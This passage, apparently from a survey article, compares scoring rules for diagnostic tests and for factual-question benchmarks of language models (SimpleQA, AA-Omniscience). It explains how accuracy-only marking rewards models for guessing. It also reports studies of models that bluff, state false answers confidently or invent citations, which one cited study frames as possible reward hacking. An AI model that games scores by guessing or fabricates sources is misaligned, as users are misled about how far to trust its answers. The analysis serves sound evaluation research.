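The counts are better supported than the argument. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rechecked the papers that Haiku had selected, and the team checked a few by hand and found the reports of accuracy and AUROC reliable. Sonnet's output also suggested that nearly all the decisions were separate, but the team left this out of its summary because judging this required more complex reasoning. A paper could count under several metrics, so the figures don't show how many papers relied on accuracy alone.

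### When the Brier score picks the wrong test

Averaging over every cutoff also has a drawback. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm, so a cutoff of about 5% risk is reasonable. One test detects 95% of the cases but correctly clears only 50% of the patients without spread, and for the other test these percentages are swapped.

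Among 1,000 patients, the sensitive test produces 10 misses and 400 false alarms, and the specific test produces 100 misses and 40 false alarms. At a 5% cutoff, a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, so the sensitive test does as much harm as 590 false alarms and the specific test as much as 1,940. Yet the Brier score favors the specific test, 0.14 to 0.41, if a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0. If the probabilities are instead the actual shares of patients who are sick after each result, the gap narrows to 0.117 against 0.139, but the score still favors the specific test.

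*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) repeats a smaller example of the same problem. If a patient's true risk is 10%, an estimate of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100 and an estimate of 25% has 0.1125. The 0% estimate leads to the wrong decision at cutoffs below 10%, and the 25% estimate does so at cutoffs between 10% and 25%. A doctor with a 5% cutoff would therefore do better with the 25% estimate, even though its Brier score is worse.

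Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead:

net benefit = TP − FP × c/(1 − c),

where TP is the share of all patients who are sick and treated, and FP is the share who are healthy and treated. A decision curve plots net benefit against the cutoff over the range that doctors consider reasonable, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. At any single cutoff, net benefit ranks classifiers in exactly the same order as the average of the cost D, because it equals the share of sick patients minus that average divided by 1 − c.

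### Averaging over the plausible cutoffs

Flores and colleagues accept the example but blame the range of cutoffs. Half of the Brier score's weight falls on cutoffs above 0.5, where a false alarm counts for more than a miss, and no doctor in this scenario would use one. Their remedy is to average only over a plausible range from a to b. The evaluator raises any estimate below a to a and lowers any estimate above b to b, giving q*, and does the same to the outcome y, giving y*. The clipped Brier score is then

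[(y − q*)² − (y − y*)²]/(b − a).

This is twice the average loss over the range, as the full Brier score is twice the average over all cutoffs. The published theorem omits the factor of two, but the proof includes it. The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because estimates of 30% and 90% get the same score when the range is 5% to 20%. The next table combines net benefit figures from Assel and colleagues with clipped scores from Flores and colleagues.

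| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Net benefit at 20% (higher is better) | Clipped Brier score, 5–20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Clipping ranks the sensitive test first. These four rows are easy to confirm by hand, but the same reproduction also contains an error in its results for models that output a range of probabilities. It reports a Brier score of 0.17 for a supposedly well-calibrated model and 0.15 for a version that understates every risk. Because the Brier score is proper, the well-calibrated model would have the lower score in a sample of a million. The original paper reports 0.139 and 0.154, respectively.

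A second test used records on breast cancer risk. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent the disease, but published risk cutoffs for doing so include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had adjusted one of the XGBoost versions in training to a 2% cutoff. It had by far the worst full Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other models, but its clipped score for cutoffs between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% better than theirs. The ranking stayed the same under moderate changes to the range. However, the adjusted model's losses rose steeply at higher cutoffs, so its probabilities would be a poor basis for other decisions.

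One could also average net benefit over the range, but this gives higher cutoffs more weight. Flores and colleagues also object that net benefit fixes the gain from treating a sick patient, even though that gain should be smaller for someone who finds the treatment harder to bear. Their own average fixes the harm of an untreated cancer and lets the burden of treatment vary.

### When the cutoff is known

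Clipping doesn't help a doctor who has settled on a 5% cutoff. At that cutoff, treating everyone is better than using the specific test, but the clipped score ranks the specific test higher because it is better at cutoffs above about 12%. If the cutoff is known, the right score is the cost or net benefit at that cutoff, because performance at other cutoffs doesn't affect the decision. A companion paper, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), points out that the classifier need not be calibrated elsewhere, as long as patients it scores above the cutoff c have a risk greater than c and those it scores below have a risk smaller than c.

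This argument justifies a cutoff derived from the costs of a particular decision, with errors weighted to match. It does not justify unweighted accuracy at a 10% cutoff, or a default cutoff of 0.5. It also requires the costs to be the same for everyone the classifier will serve, which is doubtful because the cutoffs used with ADNEX range from 5% to 40%. And if the disease becomes more or less common, the probabilities need adjusting, which has the same effect as moving the cutoff. The companion paper therefore recommends calibration across the range of cutoffs that such changes could produce.

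The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Assel and colleagues say they have used Brier scores early in model building, and that they did not test versions that weight false positives and false negatives differently. Van Calster and colleagues, including Vickers, recommend a decision curve, AUROC and a calibration plot, and consider the Brier score sound but not essential for judging a single model. Hoessly starts from the Brier score and advises supplementing it with measures of calibration and clinical usefulness.

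## Factual questions marked right or wrong: the SimpleQA experiment

A language model asked a factual question faces a choice like the surgeon's. It can answer and risk an error, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this marking helps hallucinations persist. Developers choose between models partly by accuracy, and guessing raises accuracy, so a change that makes a model hallucinate less can make it look worse. The article appeared in Nature in April 2026 and revises *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which the same four authors released in September 2025.

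Their experiment uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI published in 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator then answered it independently, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. To make sure the questions were hard, the team also required that at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, be wrong. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the questions had a faulty reference answer or ambiguous wording.

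In SimpleQA, a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates errors from abstentions. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. When developers report only the share of correct answers, errors and abstentions count the same. Kalai and colleagues say developers often do this, and cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3.

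### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Marking is binary if every response scores 0 or 1 and every abstention scores 0. According to Observation 1, the article's central theoretical result, an abstention is never among the best responses under binary marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

To prove it, suppose the model has no access to the answer key but can assign a probability to each possible key. Every possible key marks at least one plausible response right, so the probabilities of being right, added up over all plausible responses, total at least 1. Since there are finitely many plausible responses, at least one has a probability above zero of being right. That response has a positive expected score, while abstaining has an expected score of zero.

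Guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is tiny. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it, so over 10,000 such questions it would score about 27 points by guessing and none by abstaining. It would also state about 9,973 false birthdays without losing any points. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average.

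Accuracy is still a proper score in the limited sense explained earlier. But when a model may also abstain by reporting "I'm not sure enough to answer", accuracy ranks that report strictly below a guess. The model therefore loses points by abstaining, even when that is the honest report.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search fails to settle the question. This result depends on every abstention scoring zero, which isn't the case in BBQ, a test for social bias. One BBQ question asks which of two people, described only by their religion, probably planted a bomb. The answer key lists "unknown" as correct, so declining to name anyone earns the point.

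### Ten popular evaluations

To find out how common binary marking is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing evaluations. The other two are for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The four leaderboards together contain ten evaluations.

| How the evaluation marks a response | Evaluations | Credit for "I don't know" |
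|---|---|---|
| Right option chosen, or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Answer equivalent to the reference | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Right option or equivalent answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Instructions followed | IFEval | None |
| Software tests passed | SWE-bench | None |
| Language model grades on a 10-point scale | WildBench | Partial |

Four of the ten evaluations use a language model to grade at least some responses. These graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which rewards bluffing even more than Observation 1 implies.

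The review shows what the best-known scoreboards reward, but it does not survey the whole field. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some, including BBQ, do accept "I don't know". Also, not every entry in the last column is a defect. A hit rate can suit SWE-bench if developers test each repair before using it.

### Two models that trade places

An experiment with two small OpenAI models shows what binary marking can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, first as plain questions and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only right answers earn credit.

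| | GPT-5-mini, plain question | o4-mini, plain question | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

On plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate but makes almost four times as many errors. An earlier OpenAI comparison, in the web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a smaller gap in accuracy, 24% to 22%, and a similar gap in errors, 75% to 26%. When both models are prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The lead o4-mini had on plain questions therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

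The table also shows that instructing GPT-5-mini to guess reduced its abstention rate by 61.7 percentage points, while its rate of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its rate of wrong answers rose by 55.9. This suggests that only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. GPT-5-mini therefore had some ability to identify questions it was likely to get wrong, but accuracy does not reward abstaining on them.

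### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. The model from the first section, which is 70% sure of its answer, expects 0.4 points from answering when L = 1 and should answer. When L = 3 it expects to lose 0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but that is a slip: a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds.)

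This is the same cutoff as for diagnostic tests, with L as the harm of a wrong answer and 1 as the harm of withholding a right one. Kalai and colleagues credit the approach to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition, and exams such as the American SAT once used it. An evaluator can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

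The article's new proposal is to tell the model the penalty. It calls a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions will count. The evaluator adds a sentence to each question, for example that an error loses one point and that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. A question that doesn't mention the marking has a closed rubric.

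The added sentence matters because no penalty is right for every use. A wrong guess about an acronym's meaning does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could do a great deal. If the evaluator hides the penalty, a model can lose simply because its developer assumed a different one. With an open rubric, the best policy at every penalty is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The 2025 version calls this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

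At any one threshold the score is proper but not strictly proper, like the cost of a diagnosis at a single cutoff, and averaging over many thresholds fixes this in the same way. Suppose the evaluator asks the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above the threshold. If abstaining earns t, the model's average score is

q + ∫_q^1 t dt = 1 − (1 − q)²/2 if its answer is right, and

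∫_q^1 t dt = 1/2 − q²/2 if its answer is wrong.

Each of these is a constant minus half the Brier score. The constant is larger for a right answer, so the average rewards both knowing the answer and acting on an honest estimate of the chance of being right. The experiment used four thresholds, which give a coarse version of the same test.

### Four models with a way to abstain

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to find out which ways of marking would favour a developer who adopts a simple fix for hallucination. With this fix, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

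There was good reason to expect this to work, because Wei and colleagues had asked four OpenAI models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right.

The team ran the models with and without the fix, and with closed and open rubrics. Each cell in the next table gives the average score without the fix, followed by the score with it. When L = 0, the score is accuracy.

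| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

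Ordinary accuracy, in the first column, fell for all four models. The scores in every other column rose, and all the differences are statistically significant. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix each time.

With a closed rubric, the score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns are enough to work out how often each model was wrong and how often it abstained:

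| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

For each right answer it lost, Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two errors and GPT-5 more than four. The fix is worth adopting if the penalty on the errors it avoids outweighs the right answers it loses. This is true for any penalty per error above about 0.53 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.41 for Grok 4, 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.23 for GPT-5. Even a penalty of 0.6 points per error would have reversed the verdict on all four models.

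The closed-rubric column for L = 1 shows that the fix raises scores under a penalty even when the model isn't told about the penalty. The open rubric, which states the penalty, changes how the models answer. Without the fix, stating the penalty raised the L = 1 score from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the one sentence stating the penalty raised the score as much as answering twice and comparing the answers did. The fix adds less when the penalty is stated, because the models already abstain more.

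When wrong answers carry no penalty, an open rubric also separates a model's knowledge from its caution. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on a third of the plain questions, gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess, while no other model gained more than one.

The gains from the fix at L = 0 with an open rubric need a caveat because they come from a different procedure. By Observation 1, abstaining when two answers disagree can't be the best policy when there is no penalty, so the team instead asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. The article presents this as a strength of open rubrics, since a developer can adapt a technique to the stated marking. But a developer with a closed rubric could also pick the better of two answers, and would probably gain a little accuracy too. The clearest evidence for the thesis is the contrast between the first two columns, where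 the answers are the same and only the marking differs.

### Scores below zero

The team also stated penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the fix improved every score. Without the fix, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering. A score is negative exactly when the share of attempted answers that are right is below t. So when told to answer only if more than 75% likely to be right, the models got fewer than 75% of their answers right, and at the 90% threshold they got fewer than 90% right.

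Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, and the models did answer too often given the penalty for wrong answers. SimpleQA exaggerates the problem, though. At L = 9 the score turns negative once more than 10% of the attempted answers are wrong, and flaws in roughly 3% of the questions could account for a good part of that 10%. Google has since released SimpleQA Verified, which, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, has a more accurate answer key, fewer near-duplicate questions and a better balance of topics.

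The annotators also kept only questions that at least one earlier model response had gotten wrong. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will tend to look overconfident on a set with an unusual number of misleading questions. The bias should be largest for the GPT-4 models that the annotators used and smaller for models from other companies.

High penalties can also produce odd rankings when models aren't told about them. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, re-scored the results for eight models in the original SimpleQA paper. GPT-4o was second on accuracy with 38.2%, but a penalty of 1 put it sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5.1% right and declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first with 5.7% right. A hypothetical model that always abstained would have beaten all eight at both penalties.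 The ranking at a penalty of 2 is correct for a user who loses two points from an error and gains one from a right answer, but it is weak evidence of which model knows the most. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing results for a range of penalties, together with each model's abstention rate.

### Errors from before any benchmark

Some hallucination comes from pretraining rather than from how benchmarks are marked. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Its training loss is the log loss, which is strictly proper. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces falsehoods even if the text contains no errors. A model with no information about someone's birthday may spread its probability over 365 dates, but if it then picks one to complete a sentence, it will almost always be wrong. In a simplified setting with arbitrary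 facts like these, they prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a model's output can't depend on answers it has never seen, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, and binary marking can at most explain why it leaves so many of these errors in place.

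### Does the marking cause the guessing?

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting one particular fix. It didn't involve training models or observing developers' decisions. The claim that accuracy-based leaderboards perpetuate hallucination also requires that developers reject such fixes because they lower accuracy, and that their models would hallucinate less if the leaderboards changed. Kalai and colleagues argue for both points from the way companies use scores to select data, architectures and algorithms. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives.

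Developers can resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it abstained on most of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy than its predecessor. In the original SimpleQA results from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet left about 75% of the questions unanswered. Ravikumar, who supports the reform, says the strongest objection to it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all taught their models to abstain more appropriately while the main leaderboards stayed the same. He replies that such training helps only when a model recognizes its own uncertainty. He cites a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues in which further training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and Ravikumar presents his explanation as a conjecture.

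*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the incentive account beside two rival explanations, one of which is that human raters, whose preferences guide later training, favour responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats evaluation as amplifying errors that have deeper causes, and adds that fine-tuning often makes a model's probabilities more extreme. If raters reward a confident tone, a model could learn to bluff even if every leaderboard penalized errors.

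The third account is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* replies that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output, so an abstention would seem to count as a failure too, as it does on a leaderboard.

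In a related case, Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to determine whether language models invent citations because training rewards it or because they can't find real sources. The study put 900 questions to models at different stages of training and checked whether the sources they cited exist. Some questions had a real but obscure source, and others had none. A model that invents citations only because it can't find the right one should behave much the same on both kinds of question, since it can't produce a real source for either, while a model that has learned to look well sourced might treat them differently.

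Models with further training after pretraining invented citations at a far higher rate than models with only pretraining, 56.7% against 4.8%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the first group but not, on average, in the second. These results fit the incentive account. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they don't have. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward responsible would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The section on right-or-wrong training rewards describes experiments of this kind with factual questions.

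### Questions that arrive without a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because users rarely tell a model how serious an error would be for them. Even if open rubrics work as intended on a benchmark, a model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing the rest of the time. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured how models responded to an instruction in the prompt and didn't test whether training with such instructions would carry over to ordinary questions.

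They suggest that a closed-rubric test could instead use penalties suited to each question and leave the model to judge the stakes. The test would reward a model for being more careful about an elevator's capacity than about an acronym. But someone would have to decide how bad each error is, and stating the penalty was meant to avoid that dispute.

Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out much of what people do when they are unsure. Someone might say "I'd guess 1987", give a decade instead of a year, or ask what the question means. SimpleQA's grader marks a hedged wrong answer as incorrect, just like a confident one, and can give a hedged right answer full marks. A model that is 60% sure of an answer therefore scores no higher for saying so, with or without an error penalty. A penalty can teach the model when to abstain, but only a score that uses its stated confidence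 can reward it for telling the user how far to trust an answer.

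## Subtracting points for wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

At least one public leaderboard already subtracts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The team works at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers and publishes the results.

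An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The team tested the questions on models from many labs to make sure the final set was hard. Models must answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

### How the index marks an answer

A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that says the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. The headline score, the Omniscience Index, is

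index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

It runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing but still count in the total.

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues describe it as an instruction to answer only if confident, and its wording includes the reason that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A model can infer that an error scores lower than an abstention, but not how much lower. The index therefore depends partly on how well a model guesses the evaluator's threshold. An open rubric would make that guess unnecessary.

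The marking also gives no credit for a useful hedge. One example written for the grader asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. A response that admits ignorance but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet counts as not attempted, so it scores zero, the same as a bare "I don't know".

### The launch results

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had a hallucination rate of 48%, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

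Among models with published weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, although no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for an error. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

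The abstaining model's high rank is correct for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Halving the penalty is justified if a wrong answer harms users half as much as a right one helps them, but not just because the ranking looks odd. As with SimpleQA, the low scores also reflect the choice of hard questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

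### What the hallucination rate measures

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of errors among the questions a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of all questions a model answers incorrectly, though readers often confuse the two. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, a hallucination rate of 86% and an index of 20. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 57 right. It answered 86% of the other 43 incorrectly, which is about 37 questions, and gave a partial answer or no answer to the remaining six. The index is 57 − 37 = 20.

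The same confusion affects comparisons between models. The arrowtsx.dev post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains the rate correctly, but its summary line says GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than the open-weight GLM-5.2. This is the ratio of their hallucination rates, 86% and 28%, and it would hold across all questions only if both models had the same accuracy. If GLM-5.2 had got 30% of the questions right, for example, it would have been wrong on about 20% of them, and GPT-5.5 would have made not quite twice as many errors.

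A model with a higher hallucination rate can make fewer errors if it answers more questions correctly, because it has fewer left to get wrong. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead shortly after the launch with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its hallucination rate was 88%, seven points above that of GPT-5 (high). But its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's, so it answered roughly 40% of the questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5 (high).

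At the other extreme, a model that never answers has a rate of zero. On a later version of the original leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one, which matters to a developer trying to reduce wrong guesses. A user who has received an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are right. Excluding partial answers, that share was about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus, 44% for GPT-5 (high) and 42% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but its answers were no more likely to be right than those of GPT-5 (high).

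### How the penalty decides the ranking

Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered incorrectly. A model's score at any penalty L is then 100 × (correct − L × incorrect) / all questions. The next table gives these scores for three models from the launch, calculated from the rounded figures that Artificial Analysis published. The last row uses a measure from SimpleQA, explained below.

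| | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36% | 16% | 39% |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | 26% | 81% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 31% | 22% | 49% |
| Score with no penalty | 36 | 16 | 39 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 5 | −6 | −10 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −50 | −109 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Each of the three models ranks first at one of the penalties, and raising the penalty from 0 to 3 reverses their order. GPT-5 (high) loses its lead over Claude 4.1 Opus once the penalty exceeds about 0.2, because per hundred questions it got three more right but about 19 more wrong.

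The choice between the two Claude models depends more on the user. Per hundred questions, Opus gave 20 more right answers than Haiku and about nine more wrong ones, so it scores higher until the penalty reaches about 2.3. One line of the launch announcement lists Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% instead of 26%. With that rate, Opus would lead until the penalty reached about 2.8, and Haiku would still lead at a penalty of 3.

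With a penalty of 3, all three models score below zero, but this calculation assumes their answers stay the same. If the prompt had stated that penalty, the models would probably have abstained more often, as other models did on SimpleQA, and might have ranked differently.

The index applies the same penalty to all 42 topics, although the harm from an error varies between them. An evaluator could set a separate penalty for each field, or average the score over a plausible range of penalties, as with the medical cutoffs. Publishing the shares of right and wrong answers is simpler and lets each user apply their own penalty.

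### Why the SimpleQA F-score rewards guessing

Wei and colleagues summarized their SimpleQA results with an F-score instead of a fixed penalty. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among attempted questions. If c is the number of right answers, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (attempted + total).

The first share alone would reward guessing on every question, while the second alone would reward answering only the question the model is most sure of and abstaining on the rest. The F-score combines them to prevent both extremes, and a model that always abstains scores zero instead of ranking fourth.

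Now suppose a model is considering one more answer, which has probability p of being right. Attempting it adds 1 to the denominator and 2p, on average, to the numerator. The expected F-score rises if

2(c + p) / (attempted + 1 + total) > 2c / (attempted + total),

which simplifies to p > c / (attempted + total), or p > F/2. A model therefore gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score.

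For Claude 4.1 Opus, with an F-score of 0.43, guessing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above about 22%. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the threshold is about 12%. The F-score thus rewards the lower-scoring model for guesses that are less likely to be right, although a false statement does a user the same harm whichever model makes it. Since F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so the F-score never makes abstaining worthwhile when the chance of being right is higher than that, even for users who lose much more from an error than they gain from a right answer.

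A threshold of F/2 corresponds to an error penalty of L = F/(2 − F), which is about 0.27 for Opus and 0.13 for Haiku. Because these penalties are low, the F-score ranks GPT-5 (high) far above Haiku and almost level with Opus, while the Omniscience Index ranks it last of the three.

### Results on version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The index kept its penalty of 1 but is now called the Net Score.

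Before Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had already scored about 43 on the original questions, so most of the rise since the launch is not due to the new ones.

The ranking still depends on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its Net Score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its Net Score together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if there is no penalty for errors, but Carbon overtakes it at a penalty of about 0.5. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

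Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on Net Score. To score below Fable 5.1 with so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Two releases from September 2026, both tested on the original questions, show the difference between answering more often and knowing better when to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. These changes cancel out at the index's penalty of 1, so the score stayed the same. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Fable 5 under a smaller penalty and lower under a larger one.

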